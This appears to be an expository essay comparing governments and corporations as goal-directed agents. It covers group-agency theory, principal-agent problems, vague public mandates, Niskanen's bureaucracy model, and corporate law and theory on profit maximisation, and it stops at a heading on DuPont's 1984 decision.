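# Governments and corporations as goal-directed institutions: mandates, profit, accountability and the capacity for harm

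## What it means for a government or a company to have a goal

Governments and companies are organisations that can outlive everyone who works in them. Both own property, sign contracts, employ staff and make decisions that change the lives of strangers. People commonly say that a health ministry wants fewer smokers or that a carmaker wants a bigger share of the market, and economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about how literally to take these statements. Governments and companies also differ considerably in the goals that laws and owners set for them, how strongly they reward success, who can stop them and the force they can use. These differences may help explain how each comes to do serious harm.

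People who think about advanced AI compare it to companies and states because these are the nearest existing thing to powerful agents that are not individual humans. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List even treats them as AI systems whose hardware is social rather than electronic. The choice of institution also matters. In 2022, the researcher Katja Grace used the record of corporations to cast doubt on an argument for AI risk, and a critic responded with the record of governments.

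### The basic terms

A public body is a government, or an agency of one, that a political process funds and directs. A city's water department is a public body, because the elected council sets its budget and chooses its head. A company is a business corporation whose owners have a right to its profit, such as a firm that bottles spring water and pays its shareholders out of what remains after the bills. ("Corporation" is another word for the same thing.)

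A mandate is the purpose that a law, charter or constitution assigns to an institution. For example, a statute might order a water department to supply every household with safe water. An objective is what the institution's decisions tend to advance, whatever its documents say. If the department puts off replacing its pipes year after year to keep water bills low before elections, then low bills are at least a large part of its objective. A constraint is a condition that the institution has to meet regardless of its objective. A bottling company must pay its debts as they fall due, whether it is pursuing profit or its founder's wish to make a perfect bottle.

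An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a bottling company's pumps lower the water table and a farmer's well runs dry, the farmer bears part of the cost of sales he had no say in.

The economists Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to decide. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The bottler's chief executive, for example, is the agent of its shareholders, and she may value a company jet more than they do. The principal can pay to monitor the agent, and the agent can pay to give guarantees of good conduct, but some loss usually remains after both have spent as much as is worthwhile. Jensen and Meckling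 find the problem in government bureaus, universities and unions as well as in firms.

In philosophy and computer science, "agent" also commonly means anything that pursues goals, with or without an employer. Korinek and Balwit (2022) need both senses in *Aligned with Whom?* and regret the clash. A "group agent" is an agent in this second sense, an organisation whose decisions are coherent enough to be explained by its own goals and beliefs.

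### When an organisation counts as an agent

List gives three conditions for being an agent in this wider sense. The thing must have states that represent how the world is, states that encode how it would like the world to be, and a capacity to act on the second in light of the first. His example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to get it. The water department plausibly meets these conditions too. Its reservoir readings and demand forecasts serve as beliefs, its budget priorities serve as desires, and it acts by sending crews out to dig.

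List argues that firms and states count as agents because social science explains them badly otherwise. Economists model the firm as a rational maximiser of profit, and one school of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two players in a game. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree deeply, so long as goals at the level of the group still explain what it does. List excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street and, less obviously, workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. Strikers may share an intention and bring about a joint result, but the agents are still the individual strikers.

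A group's views cannot always be found by adding up its members' views, so "the court thinks" is not always shorthand for "most of the judges think". List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show why with a case from legal scholarship in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it.

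| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the court votes question by question, its findings are inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent. It finds, by two to one each time, that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable.

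List and Pettit prove that no rule for turning members' judgments into group judgments can meet all of the following conditions at once. The rule must work for any mix of views that members might rationally hold, ignore who holds which view, and treat every proposition alike. The resulting group judgments must be complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent, and closed under logic (the group accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts).

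In a three-member court, if the rule ignores who casts each vote and treats all propositions alike, only the number of votes can matter. In the table, "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" each have two votes, and "liable" has one. If two votes are enough, the court accepts that there was a valid contract and a breach but no liability, which is a contradiction. If two votes are not enough, the court cannot accept "not liable", so it must accept "liable" on a single vote, even though it does not accept the valid contract that liability requires.

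So a group that wants coherent views has to give up one of the demands, and List and Pettit describe how real groups do it. Some hope their members' views will converge. If the members can be lined up from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition all stand to one side of its opponents, majority voting (with an odd number of voters) gives the views of the member in the middle. Other groups give somebody authority, as companies do with their directors, subject to a shareholder revolt. Others vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion from them. In the court's case, this leads to a finding of liability that two of the three judges reject.

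A company can even hold a view that none of its members holds. In another of their examples, three workers who own their company decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so if the company votes on the conditions separately, it buys the guard.

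Groups accept such results because they are held to their past decisions. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, each by majority vote, and in September must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. A third sincere majority vote could easily make its programme inconsistent. If the party wants voters to believe its programme, it needs a procedure that can overrule its members' latest vote. So does a company with creditors or a ministry that has to defend its decisions in court.

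### Purpose on paper, objective in practice, aims of the staff

An institution's "goal" can mean the mandate in its founding documents, the objective its decisions reveal, or the private aims of the people inside it. Much confusion comes from using evidence about one of these to answer a question about another.

Mandates tend to be deliberately vague. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's distinction between official goals, which are "purposely vague and general", and operative goals, which specify where the money will come from and which other goals will lose out. Kerr's example of an official goal is that all Americans are entitled to health care. Hardly anyone objects to it, but it doesn't help an official choose between a new clinic and more nurses.

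People announce even an institution's operative goals, but an observer has to infer its objective. Korinek and Balwit write that one can work out an agent's actions from a full account of its goals, and infer its goals from its actions. Inferring goals is hard in practice because two quite different objectives will often lead to the same decision, so the informative cases are those where they would lead to different decisions.

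An institution can act as if it has a goal that differs from its mandate. For example, a ferry licensing office might have a legal duty to secure safe and affordable crossings. For ten years it rejects nearly every new operator over small doubts in the paperwork, but when an inspector reports rust in the hull of a boat that has been licensed for decades, it renews the licence anyway. Concern for safety could explain the refusals but not the renewal. Both decisions fit the goal of avoiding any accident that newspapers could trace to a newly granted licence. Nobody in the office needs to have that goal. The director wants two quiet years before her pension, the clerks want to go home at five, and the inspector cares about the passengers. The pattern arises because refusing a newcomer takes one signature and refusing a renewal takes three.

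Now imagine a furniture maker whose annual report promises chairs that last for generations. Whenever timber gets dearer it uses thinner boards and keeps its prices where they were, and it has closed its repair workshop, which lost money. On that evidence its objective is profit. Then the chief executive pays far too much for a rival firm, against the advice of his own finance staff, because he would like to run the largest furniture company in the country. The purchase serves neither the promise in the annual report nor the shareholders, and a story about principals and agents explains it better than any story about what the company is after. (If the board let him do this every year, though, growth would have become the company's objective, and an observer would be right to say so.)

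People's private aims can serve an institution's goal or conflict with it, depending on the institution's rules. Kerr, who admits to some oversimplification, assumes that an army's goal is to win and that a front-line soldier's goal is to get home alive. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, so obeying orders served both goals. Soldiers in Vietnam also wanted to get home alive, but they went home when their tour of duty ended, whatever the state of the war, and by Kerr's account those who mutinied were more likely to be given a rest than punished.

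### Do institutions have goals at all?

Jensen and Meckling think that governments and companies do not have goals of their own. They call most organisations, including cities, states and the US federal government, legal fictions, meaning constructs that let the law treat an organisation as if it were an individual. In their view, an organisation consists of people with conflicting objectives and a web of contracts that brings those objectives into balance. A firm therefore behaves like a market. People do not attribute intentions to the wheat market, and Jensen and Meckling write that it is "seriously misleading" to ask what a firm's objective should be.

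Jensen and Meckling are surely right that institutions act only through people, and that an economist who treats the firm as a black box will miss what managers spend on themselves, such as the chief executive's jet. Their comparison of the firm to the wheat market seems weaker. A company has a board that can decide for it and rules that settle what counts as its decision, whereas nobody can decide for the wheat market. Anyone who holds the contractual view also has trouble avoiding a question posed in *Against Corporate Contractualism*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, "The right incentive toward what purpose?" Jensen and Meckling measure the cost of a wayward manager against the owners' interests, so their account still gives the firm a purpose, which it takes from the owners.

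People who believe in group agents sometimes claim too much as well. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) cites Apple's dismissal of its founder Steve Jobs in 1985 as a clear sign that a large company is an agent distinct from even its most powerful member. The dismissal does show that Apple was not the same thing as Jobs, but a sceptic can say that rival managers pushed him out. Kuipers accepts that one could see it this way, but answers that such politics is how a company decides.

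Another weakness of the voting example is that it assumes members vote sincerely. Suppose the court votes on premises first. Judge 1 believes there was a contract, but sees that the court is about to find the defendant liable and votes "no" on the contract to prevent it. The premise now fails by two to one, and the defendant is found not liable. Anyone who explained the verdict by the court's opinion of the contract would miss Judge 1's tactic. List and Pettit's theorem still holds, but it leaves open how often a real group's beliefs result from its procedure and how often from tactical voting.

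The better reason to say that institutions have goals is that it helps us predict what they will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" on the assumption that it has beliefs and goals counts as an agent. Someone who knows only that the furniture maker pursues profit can guess that it will thin its boards again the next time timber prices rise, and that it will raise its own prices if its main competitor folds. They can guess this without knowing who works there, and the guess would probably still hold if the entire staff were replaced. A complete account of the members, their aims and their contracts might predict more, but outsiders almost never have one. For Dennett, being predictable in this way is all there is to being an agent, while List makes the stronger claim that successful prediction is evidence that the agent is real.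 Korinek and Balwit ask only whether the description is useful, which makes agency a matter of degree and context, and that is enough for comparing governments with companies.

It also leaves room for institutions that are poor candidates. The legal scholar Ryan Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, argues that the US Congress has few if any intentions as a single body. The usual reason, which he traces to the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, is that the wishes of so many members do not add up to one. Doerfler thinks the real reason is a lack of delegation. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its staff have never heard of, because they share an understanding that the general counsel decides such things. Members of Congress have no such understanding about the sponsors of a bill. (Courts must still read statutes as if a single author had meant something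 by them, and Doerfler recommends that they treat this as a useful fiction.)

By that standard, a ministry with a minister and a chain of command is more like a company than like the legislature that approves its budget. A government as a whole may act fairly predictably towards a foreign rival, as the Cold War models assumed, while its members disagree about the purpose of its latest farm bill.

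## The public-benefit mandate: many goals and no agreed weights

Legislators who disagree about the purpose of a farm bill can still pass it, and an agency then has to carry it out. Most laws that create a public body name a public benefit but don't say what officials should do when benefits conflict. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, the economist Tirole (1993) quotes two American examples. The Department of Labor is charged with "fostering, promoting, and developing the welfare of the wage earners of the United States", and the Department of State with "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States".

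The first of these does put wage earners ahead of employers. But suppose a new limit on dust in sawmills would prevent 40 cases of lung disease a year and close mills that employ 300 people. Wage earners would gain health but lose wages. "Welfare" covers both, and the wording doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

Having several goals would not be much of a problem if somebody had fixed that rate. If Congress valued preventing one case of disease at five jobs, the cases prevented by the dust limit would be worth 200 jobs against the 300 lost, and the department would drop the limit. At ten jobs per case they would be worth 400, and the department would adopt it. Tirole points out that officials could follow a formula with explicit weights as readily as managers follow an instruction to make a profit, provided they could measure everything in the formula.

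Legislatures rarely write such formulas. Pandey and Wright give two reasons in *Connecting the Dots in Public Management* (2006). Legislators have too little time to settle every question they take on, and vague wording helps them politically because people who want different things can vote for the same law. The agency then has to deal with the disagreement. Taxpayers also pay for many programmes that mainly benefit other people, and they expect these programmes to be fair and accountable as well as efficient.

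### How agencies differ from companies

Tirole lists four differences between agencies and companies, the first being that agencies have many goals. Governments often step in because the pursuit of profit has led to a bad result, such as a polluted river, so they can't tell their agencies to pursue profit too. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Even if it could measure both the pollution and the cost, nobody could write a contract in advance that covers everything that determines what is reasonable, because that depends on the available technology, unemployment and atmospheric conditions.

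Agencies also lack comparisons. If General Motors has a bad year, its owners can look at Ford's results to see whether the managers or the car market were at fault. The US tax service has no domestic rival, so an observer can compare it as a whole only with tax services abroad. (Its individual tax collectors are easy to compare with each other, and public schools and hospitals often have private competitors.)

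The third difference is that an agency's ultimate principals, the citizens, want different things from each other and change their minds, whereas shareholders mostly want the value of the company to rise, this year and next. A railway ministry's engineers might spend 15 years building an excellent line, and by the time it opens the voters may have elected a government that prefers roads.

Finally, ownership is dispersed. Large companies have thousands of small shareholders, but they also have a few big ones, as well as banks and a board, with the money and motive to watch the managers. Parties, interest groups and legislative committees do some of this monitoring for citizens, though their interests can differ from those of the people they represent. Voters can remove a government, much as a buyer can take over a badly run firm, but they have to replace the whole government at once, and they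 may do so because their tastes have changed rather than because it performed badly.

Tirole insists that all these are differences of degree. Members of a cooperative or a family firm often disagree about what it is for, and formal arrangements for monitoring agencies are often more developed than those for monitoring companies. His list also mixes two kinds of problem. A company with no competitors and a million small shareholders would be hard to supervise, but everyone would still know what its profit was. The missing weights and the changing tastes are more basic, because they leave it unclear what good supervision would be aiming at. (All four help to explain why public bodies seldom tie pay closely to results.)

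### Do public managers find their goals vague?

In surveys, public managers mostly don't complain about having complex and ambiguous goals. In 2000, the public administration scholars Rainey and Bozeman reviewed two decades of research and found that public managers answered questions about their goals much as business managers did, even though scholars agreed almost unanimously that public organisations have more complex and ambiguous goals than firms. The public managers weren't just reluctant to complain, because they reported far tighter rules on personnel and purchasing than business managers did.

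The results of an earlier survey by Lan and Rainey (1992) went further against expectations. Public managers described their organisations' goals as clearer, and their organisations as more effective at achieving them, than private managers did. Lan and Rainey checked whether the goals seemed clear because the public managers had made following the rules their main goal, and their evidence went against this explanation.

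The evidence for other supposed differences between the sectors is also weak. Boyne (2002), in *Public and Private Management*, checked 13 of them against 34 studies and found only three that most of the evidence supported. Later research has given somewhat more support to the idea that public managers face vaguer goals.

A survey of this kind can measure whether managers feel they know what they are supposed to do, but not whether the mandate settles the hard choices. The head of a benefits office may be certain that her job is to pay correct claims within ten days. The law behind her office may only require it to relieve hardship without discouraging work, though, and somebody above her decided long ago what that meant in practice. Two managers in the same agency could also call its goal perfectly clear and then name different goals. Business managers may have a stricter idea of clarity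 if they see sales figures every week.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring the agencies instead of the managers' impressions. In *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies* (2005), Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey measured how hard an agency's mission is to understand, and how much leeway the agency has in turning it into specific directives, judging its own progress and choosing between priorities.

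Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, applied these measures to 115 US federal agencies. Agencies that received more attention from Congress, the president and the media tended to have vaguer priorities and vaguer standards of progress. The link between attention from Congress and vague priorities was weaker in agencies with a governing board, fixed terms for their heads or legal requirements about who could lead them. None of these arrangements weakened the link with attention from the president. This correlation could arise because politicians' attention makes an agency's goals vaguer, or because politicians and journalists are drawn to agencies whose goals people already dispute.

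Agencies with vague goals seem to perform worse. In *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, Chun and Rainey compared measures of goal ambiguity with a survey of federal employees from 2000. Agencies with vaguer directives and vaguer standards of progress scored lower on managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work. However, the scores came from employees' own answers, and a very difficult task could cause both vague goals and poor results. In *Navigating ambiguity in crisis*, Jeong and Song (2025) found that the association between vague goals and poor performance becomes stronger after an external shock.

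Conflicting demands may also explain some of what looks like disobedience. Pandey and Wright surveyed managers in state human service agencies and found that certain kinds of political influence were associated with vaguer goals, and that vaguer goals were associated with managers being less sure of their own roles. They suggest that an official who ignores a legislator's wishes may have several principals who want incompatible things, where an economist might see an agent who is shirking.

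### Whom the mandate covers

Officials have to give weights to people as well as to goals. Tirole notes that the best level of pollution depends partly on whom the EPA sees as its constituency. If a power station's smoke blows mostly into a neighbouring country, an environment agency that counts only its own residents will see a chimney filter as a large cost with almost no benefit, while one that counts everyone downwind may find it well worth the money. Either agency could truthfully say that it was curbing pollution at a reasonable cost.

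War makes the problem much worse. Suppose an air force plans to bomb a railway yard. If the planes fly low, it expects to lose five of its crew and kill ten nearby residents. If they fly high, it expects to lose nobody and kill 200. An air force whose mandate is to defend its own country while losing as few of its own people as possible fulfills that mandate better by flying high. The extra deaths are an externality, like the farmer's dry well in the bottling company case. The residents' main protection is a constraint, such as the laws of war, which works only if someone enforces it.

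Both purposes that Tirole quotes name Americans, or America, as the beneficiary. American diplomats may still care about foreigners, and voters often want their government to help people abroad. But those foreigners then depend on the goodwill of the people the mandate is meant to benefit.

A minority inside the country is in a different position, because the mandate formally includes it. In 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude people from military areas, citing the danger of espionage and sabotage. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the west coast, most of them American citizens, and the government held them in camps. They were part of the public the government was supposed to defend, but officials gave their freedom very little weight. Congress apologised in the Civil Liberties Act of 1988 and blamed racial prejudice, wartime hysteria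 and a failure of political leadership.

A duty to promote a country's security and well-being doesn't specify how to share them out, so a majority can reduce a minority's share almost to nothing without contradicting that duty. A government that does this may betray what governments ought to be for, but it is more likely to violate a constraint, such as a constitutional right, than the wording of its mandate. At the extreme, states have killed millions of their own people in the name of a public purpose.

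The harm a state does is poor evidence that its officials have abandoned their mandate. Although that does sometimes happen, officials also cause harm by competently pursuing a mandate that gives little or no weight to the people harmed.

### Do officials pursue the mandate at all?

The economists of the public choice school doubt that officials are trying to serve the public in the first place. They assume that people in government look after their own interests, as people in markets do. The school's most famous model of officials comes from Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, whose author had worked as an analyst in the US defence establishment. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, set out its assumptions more fully, and it needs all of these:

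1. The head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget. Niskanen argues that salary, power, reputation and patronage all grow with the budget, and that even an official who only wants to do good needs money to do it.
2. The legislature pays a lump sum for a whole programme, not a price per unit, so the bureau can make it an all-or-nothing offer.
3. The bureau is the only supplier, and only the bureau knows what the work really costs.
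4. The legislature accepts any programme that is worth at least as much to it as the budget.
5. The bureau has to deliver what it promises, so its budget must cover its costs.

In Niskanen's example, buyers value the Qth unit of a service at 200 − Q, and the average cost of producing Q units is 75 + Q/4. A competitive industry expands until buyers value the last unit at exactly its price, which happens at 100 units.

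The bureau can produce more, because it can use the surplus from the early, valuable units to cover its losses on later ones. A programme of Q units is worth 200Q − Q²/2 to the legislature and costs 75Q + Q²/4. Total value and total cost are equal at about 166.7 units, where the last unit is worth 33 and costs 158 to produce.

| | Monopoly | Competitive industry | Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 50 | 100 | 166.7 |
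| Total paid | 7,500 | 10,000 | 19,444 |
| Buyers' gain | 1,250 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Profit | 3,125 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain to those who supply labour and materials | 312.5 | 1,250 | 3,472 |
| Total gain | 4,687.5 | 6,250 | 3,472 |

In this example, the bureau does more damage by producing too much than the monopoly does by producing too little. The bureau produces every unit as cheaply as possible, so it wastes nothing in the ordinary sense. With higher demand, it would waste money. If the first unit were worth 400, the bureau would stop at 400 units, because further units would be worth nothing. It would receive 80,000 for work it could do for 70,000.

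According to Weimer's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), it troubled Niskanen that the most common case in his model implied a bureau with no internal waste. In his revised 1975 version, officials also care about the gap between their budget and the lowest possible cost. A private manager can take part of such a gap home as income. Civil service rules forbid this, so officials take it as perquisites, including an easier life because they don't have to keep everyone fully busy.

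James Buchanan, another leading figure in public choice, worried about the state as a whole. In *The Threat of Leviathan*, he contrasts a social contract among free people with Thomas Hobbes's contract between people and a sovereign master. He feared that a government created by the first kind of contract could grow beyond what its citizens had agreed to, and he wanted constitutional limits to prevent this.

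His worry applies even if officials aren't greedy. Suppose five districts split the cost of a bridge equally, paying 20 each, and the bridge is worth 30 to each of three districts and nothing to the other two. The three outvote the two, although the bridge costs 100 and is worth only 90 in total. If different majorities keep approving bridges like this, every district can end up poorer.

### The evidence on budgets and motives

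Miller and Moe think the fourth assumption is the weak point of Niskanen's model. A legislature that accepts every programme worth its cost gains nothing from the bargain, and they find it odd to assume self-interest everywhere except in the legislature. Niskanen answered that budgets pass through committees, whose members often want more of the service than other legislators do and can offer the rest of the legislature a choice between a large programme and none. Miller and Moe reply that studies of budgeting had described the appropriations committees as frugal. They add that if enthusiastic committees do cause overproduction, the legislature also deserves much of the blame for how it organises itself. In their own model, budget-maximising officials don't necessarily produce too much.

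Direct tests also give Niskanen's model limited support. McGuire (1981) presented the first in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, reasoning that if the model were right, demand for public services should look elastic, meaning that the amount bought responds more than proportionally to price. The model also restricted how demand for public employees could respond to wages. Existing research supported neither prediction. Weimer calls the overall record mixed and notes that the tests are hard to interpret because researchers must make assumptions about how closely the legislature watches. Officials who want a bigger budget may still fail to get one.

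The political scientist Julie Dolan examined the motive more directly in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002). She found that senior US federal officials tended to prefer less government spending than the general public did, even on matters their own departments handled. This counts against the first assumption, although an official can think that the government spends too much and still fight for her own division's budget. *Altruism, accountability, and transparency* (2006), a study of the heads of US state agencies, likewise argues that many officials care about the interests of wider groups and not just their own.

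Researchers call one such motive public service motivation, a disposition to act on concerns rooted in public institutions, such as civic duty. If many officials have it, Niskanen's picture of them is too bleak. But the motive may depend more on the kind of work than on whether the employer is the government. Andersen, Pallesen and Pedersen, in *Does Ownership Matter?*, compared Danish physiotherapists doing the same tasks in public and private employment and found no difference in their overall level of public service motivation.

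Vague mandates may also make public employees less motivated by duty. *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies* (Jung and Rainey, 2011) found that employees of agencies with more ambiguous goals were less likely to report that duty as a public employee motivated them to do good work.

Public service motivation is a weaker reply to Niskanen than it first appears, because he allowed for it. A doctor who runs a vaccination programme because she believes in vaccination will probably want a larger budget for it. Niskanen later acknowledged that some officials are zealots for what their bureau produces, and according to Weimer, he said he had been a zealot for efficiency himself. Dolan's finding is therefore stronger evidence against his first assumption than any evidence of public service motivation.

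Devotion to public service can also do harm. *From Idealism to Realism* (2024) reviewed 32 articles on its negative effects and found that it sometimes leads to bad outcomes, though the results varied. Such devotion also doesn't settle who counts as the public. An air force planner who cares about his country may order bombers to fly high to protect their crews, which puts civilians below at greater risk.

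## Profit as a goal and profit as a limit

Company directors rarely have to weigh jobs against cases of lung disease. They can ask instead what a decision will do to profit. But people who contrast companies with governments often confuse three claims about profit: that the law requires directors to make as much money as they legally can, that directors may do so if they and the owners want to, and that they only have to earn enough to pay the bills. The third claim leaves directors free to pursue other goals, such as making a better product, as long as enough people buy it.

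### Do directors have to maximise profit?

American directors have no legal duty to maximise shareholders' returns regardless of the harm to others. The common claim that they do is an exaggeration of something true, and the case usually cited for it is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919).

The Ford Motor Company made almost $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58 per cent of the shares, decided to stop paying special dividends, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and spend the surplus on doubling the factory and building an iron smelter. He said he wanted to employ more men and help them build up their lives and homes. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company, sued.

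The judges got the impression that Ford thought the company had made too much money. They wrote that a company is run "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it. They made the company pay a large dividend. But they let Ford go ahead with the factory and the smelter, because "the judges are not business experts" and a plan that lowers profit this year may raise it later. They also left wages and prices to the directors.

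Rhee (2023) writes that the court "gratuitously remarked" on the purpose of a corporation. The judges had a narrower rule available, quoted from earlier cases, that lets a court order a dividend when a company has a large surplus and its directors arbitrarily refuse to pay one.

Under the business judgment rule, courts are reluctant to second-guess directors. If a bottling company doubles its donations to the local school, a judge won't ask whether the donations raised profits enough to cover their cost. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the most important American corporate disputes, explained in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) that under this rule it does not question rational judgments that charity, higher wages or a particular corporate culture will eventually benefit stockholders.

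That case concerned craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled it and had little interest in making more money from it. eBay had bought 28.4 per cent of the shares in 2004, according to a law firm's summary of the case, Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010). After eBay began to compete with craigslist, the two men adopted a "rights plan", which deters anyone from acquiring a large block of shares. In effect, it stopped eBay from selling its stake as a single block. They said they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture from whoever might control the company after their deaths.

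The court cancelled the plan and found that the real motive was to punish eBay. Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen to form a for-profit company and had taken eBay's money, so they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. The court wrote, "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." But it did not order craigslist to charge for its advertisements. It observed that the two men could keep the culture as long as they held a majority, and that nobody could have objected if they had been the only stockholders affected. It also judged the rights plan more strictly than an ordinary business decision, because directors can misuse such devices even when they believe they are acting in good faith.

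In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, a case about whether companies could refuse on religious grounds to pay for some forms of contraception, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) majority wrote more bluntly that modern corporate law does not require companies to "pursue profit at the expense of everything else". It said, for example, that a company may spend more on pollution control than the law requires if its owners agree. But this was a remark in a case about religious freedom, and state law governs what directors owe to shareholders. The example also assumes that the owners agree, and the Dodges and eBay were shareholders who did not.

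The legal restriction is fairly narrow. Directors may not openly run a for-profit company at the expense of shareholders who object, though companies whose charters add a public purpose are a separate case. A director who raises wages because she feels sorry for the staff is safe if she can plausibly say that better-paid workers stay longer, but she is in legal trouble if she announces that the shareholders have received enough money. Most of the pressure to maximise profit comes from shareholders, who can replace a board that disappoints them, and from rivals, who can buy the company, rather than from the law.

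### The case for a single goal

Zingales, in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, traces the debate over whether directors ought to aim only at profit at least to an exchange between the lawyers Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd in the early 1930s. The most famous contribution is *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), in which the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives should aim at profit because they are handling other people's money. In his view, an executive is an employee of the owners, who generally want to make as much as possible within the law and "ethical custom". If she spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, she is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to spend the proceeds.

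Governments tax and spend too, but voters choose them, and legislatures and courts restrain them. Voters do not elect a corporate executive, and running a bottling company does not teach her how to fight inflation. Friedman thought that people who wanted less pollution should persuade a majority to vote for reducing it. He did not object to a sole owner giving up his own profits, or to people setting up a corporation to run a hospital.

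Michael Jensen based his argument more on how managers make decisions. In 1976, he and Meckling had called it misleading to ask what a firm's objective should be, but in papers of 2001 and 2002 he argued that managers should maximise the firm's long-run value. He reasoned that they need a single objective because nobody can maximise two things at once. Suppose the bottling company's board tells a manager to increase both profit and employment, and a new machine would add $200,000 a year to profit but eliminate three jobs. The manager can't tell from these instructions whether to buy the machine, and he can use them afterwards to defend either choice.

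This shows only that managers need a common scale. Tirole's point about agencies applies here too. The board could value each job at $50,000 a year and tell the manager to maximise the total. He should then buy the machine.

Jensen chose the firm's value as the scale because, under certain conditions, pursuing it is also best for society. Suppose the furniture maker spends 90 on timber and labour and sells a chair for 100. If the timber and labour would have been worth 90 to somebody else and the chair is worth 100 to its buyer, the profit of 10 is the value added by making the chair. Jensen said explicitly that this fails when there are monopolies or externalities, which he left to governments. If fumes from the varnish do 25 worth of damage to the neighbours' health, the company still earns 10, but society as a whole is 15 worse off.

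The philosopher Waheed Hussain (2012) disputes a different step in the argument. He argues that even if maximising profit were best for society, people have a personal sphere in which they don't have to do what is best for society. A baker who closes on Sundays to see her children does nothing wrong, even if opening would do more good overall. It is less clear how much of this freedom extends to the directors of a company with a million shareholders, who are mostly strangers to them and to each other.

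### Shareholders who want more than money

Politicians in both main American parties now question whether shareholder wealth should be a corporation's only aim. Bainbridge (2023) cites Joe Biden's call for an end to "shareholder capitalism" and the Republican Marco Rubio's complaint that the doctrine treats long-term harm to society as outside the realm of business decisions.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, keep Friedman's idea that managers should serve the owners, but point out that many owners care about more than money. Giving dividends to a clean-up charity, which Friedman could propose to shareholders who dislike pollution, works only if cleaning up is as cheap as not polluting. If the bottling company can save $1 million by dumping solvent that would cost $10 million to remove from the groundwater, shareholders who care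 about the groundwater would do better to forgo the $1 million. In such cases, the policy that is best for shareholders in their own judgment does not maximise the share price, and Hart and Zingales suggest letting them vote on it.

In a 2019 talk with the same title, Zingales asked whether the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods should stop selling guns, and whether Marathon Oil should stop flaring (burning off unwanted gas), even if this made the companies less valuable. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, note that a growing number of shareholders press companies to take actions that may reduce market value, which suggests that these shareholders care about more than market value.

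### Survival and the limits it sets

Friedman, Jensen, and Hart and Zingales disagree about what companies should aim at, but companies have to survive whatever their aim. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets favour profitable companies even if nobody is trying to maximise profit. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving would be on that road. An observer who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this without knowing anything about the drivers.

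Profit plays the part of petrol. A company that keeps losing money eventually runs out, whether its founder is greedy, saintly or confused, and other companies imitate the survivors. (With patient investors this can take a decade.)

Alchian argued that companies need some profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit. How much freedom that leaves them depends on competition. Craigslist could give most of its service away because it had so many users that New York estate agents would pay to reach them. Two tanneries that sell identical leather have less freedom. If one saves money by dumping its waste in the river and cuts its prices by 5 per cent, the other has to dump too, save money some other way or close. An owner who would rather not pollute may therefore do so to stay in business.

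The same need for profit prevents other kinds of harm, whether or not anyone in the company is kind. A company that clears forest to graze cattle will stop when beef no longer covers the cost of clearing. A chief executive who wanted to ruin a town out of spite would have to pay for it out of the company's earnings, and the shareholders would probably get rid of him. Much persecution costs more than it brings in, so a company that persecuted people for the sake of it would tend to lose out to one that didn't.

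Profit limits a harm according to what it costs the company, not how severe it is. Cigarette companies have made large profits from a product that has killed millions of people. Persecution can also be profitable when it supplies forced labour. A company that drops a pointless cruelty because it loses money may, for the same reason, drop a vaccine that only poor people need.

### DuPont's decision of 1984

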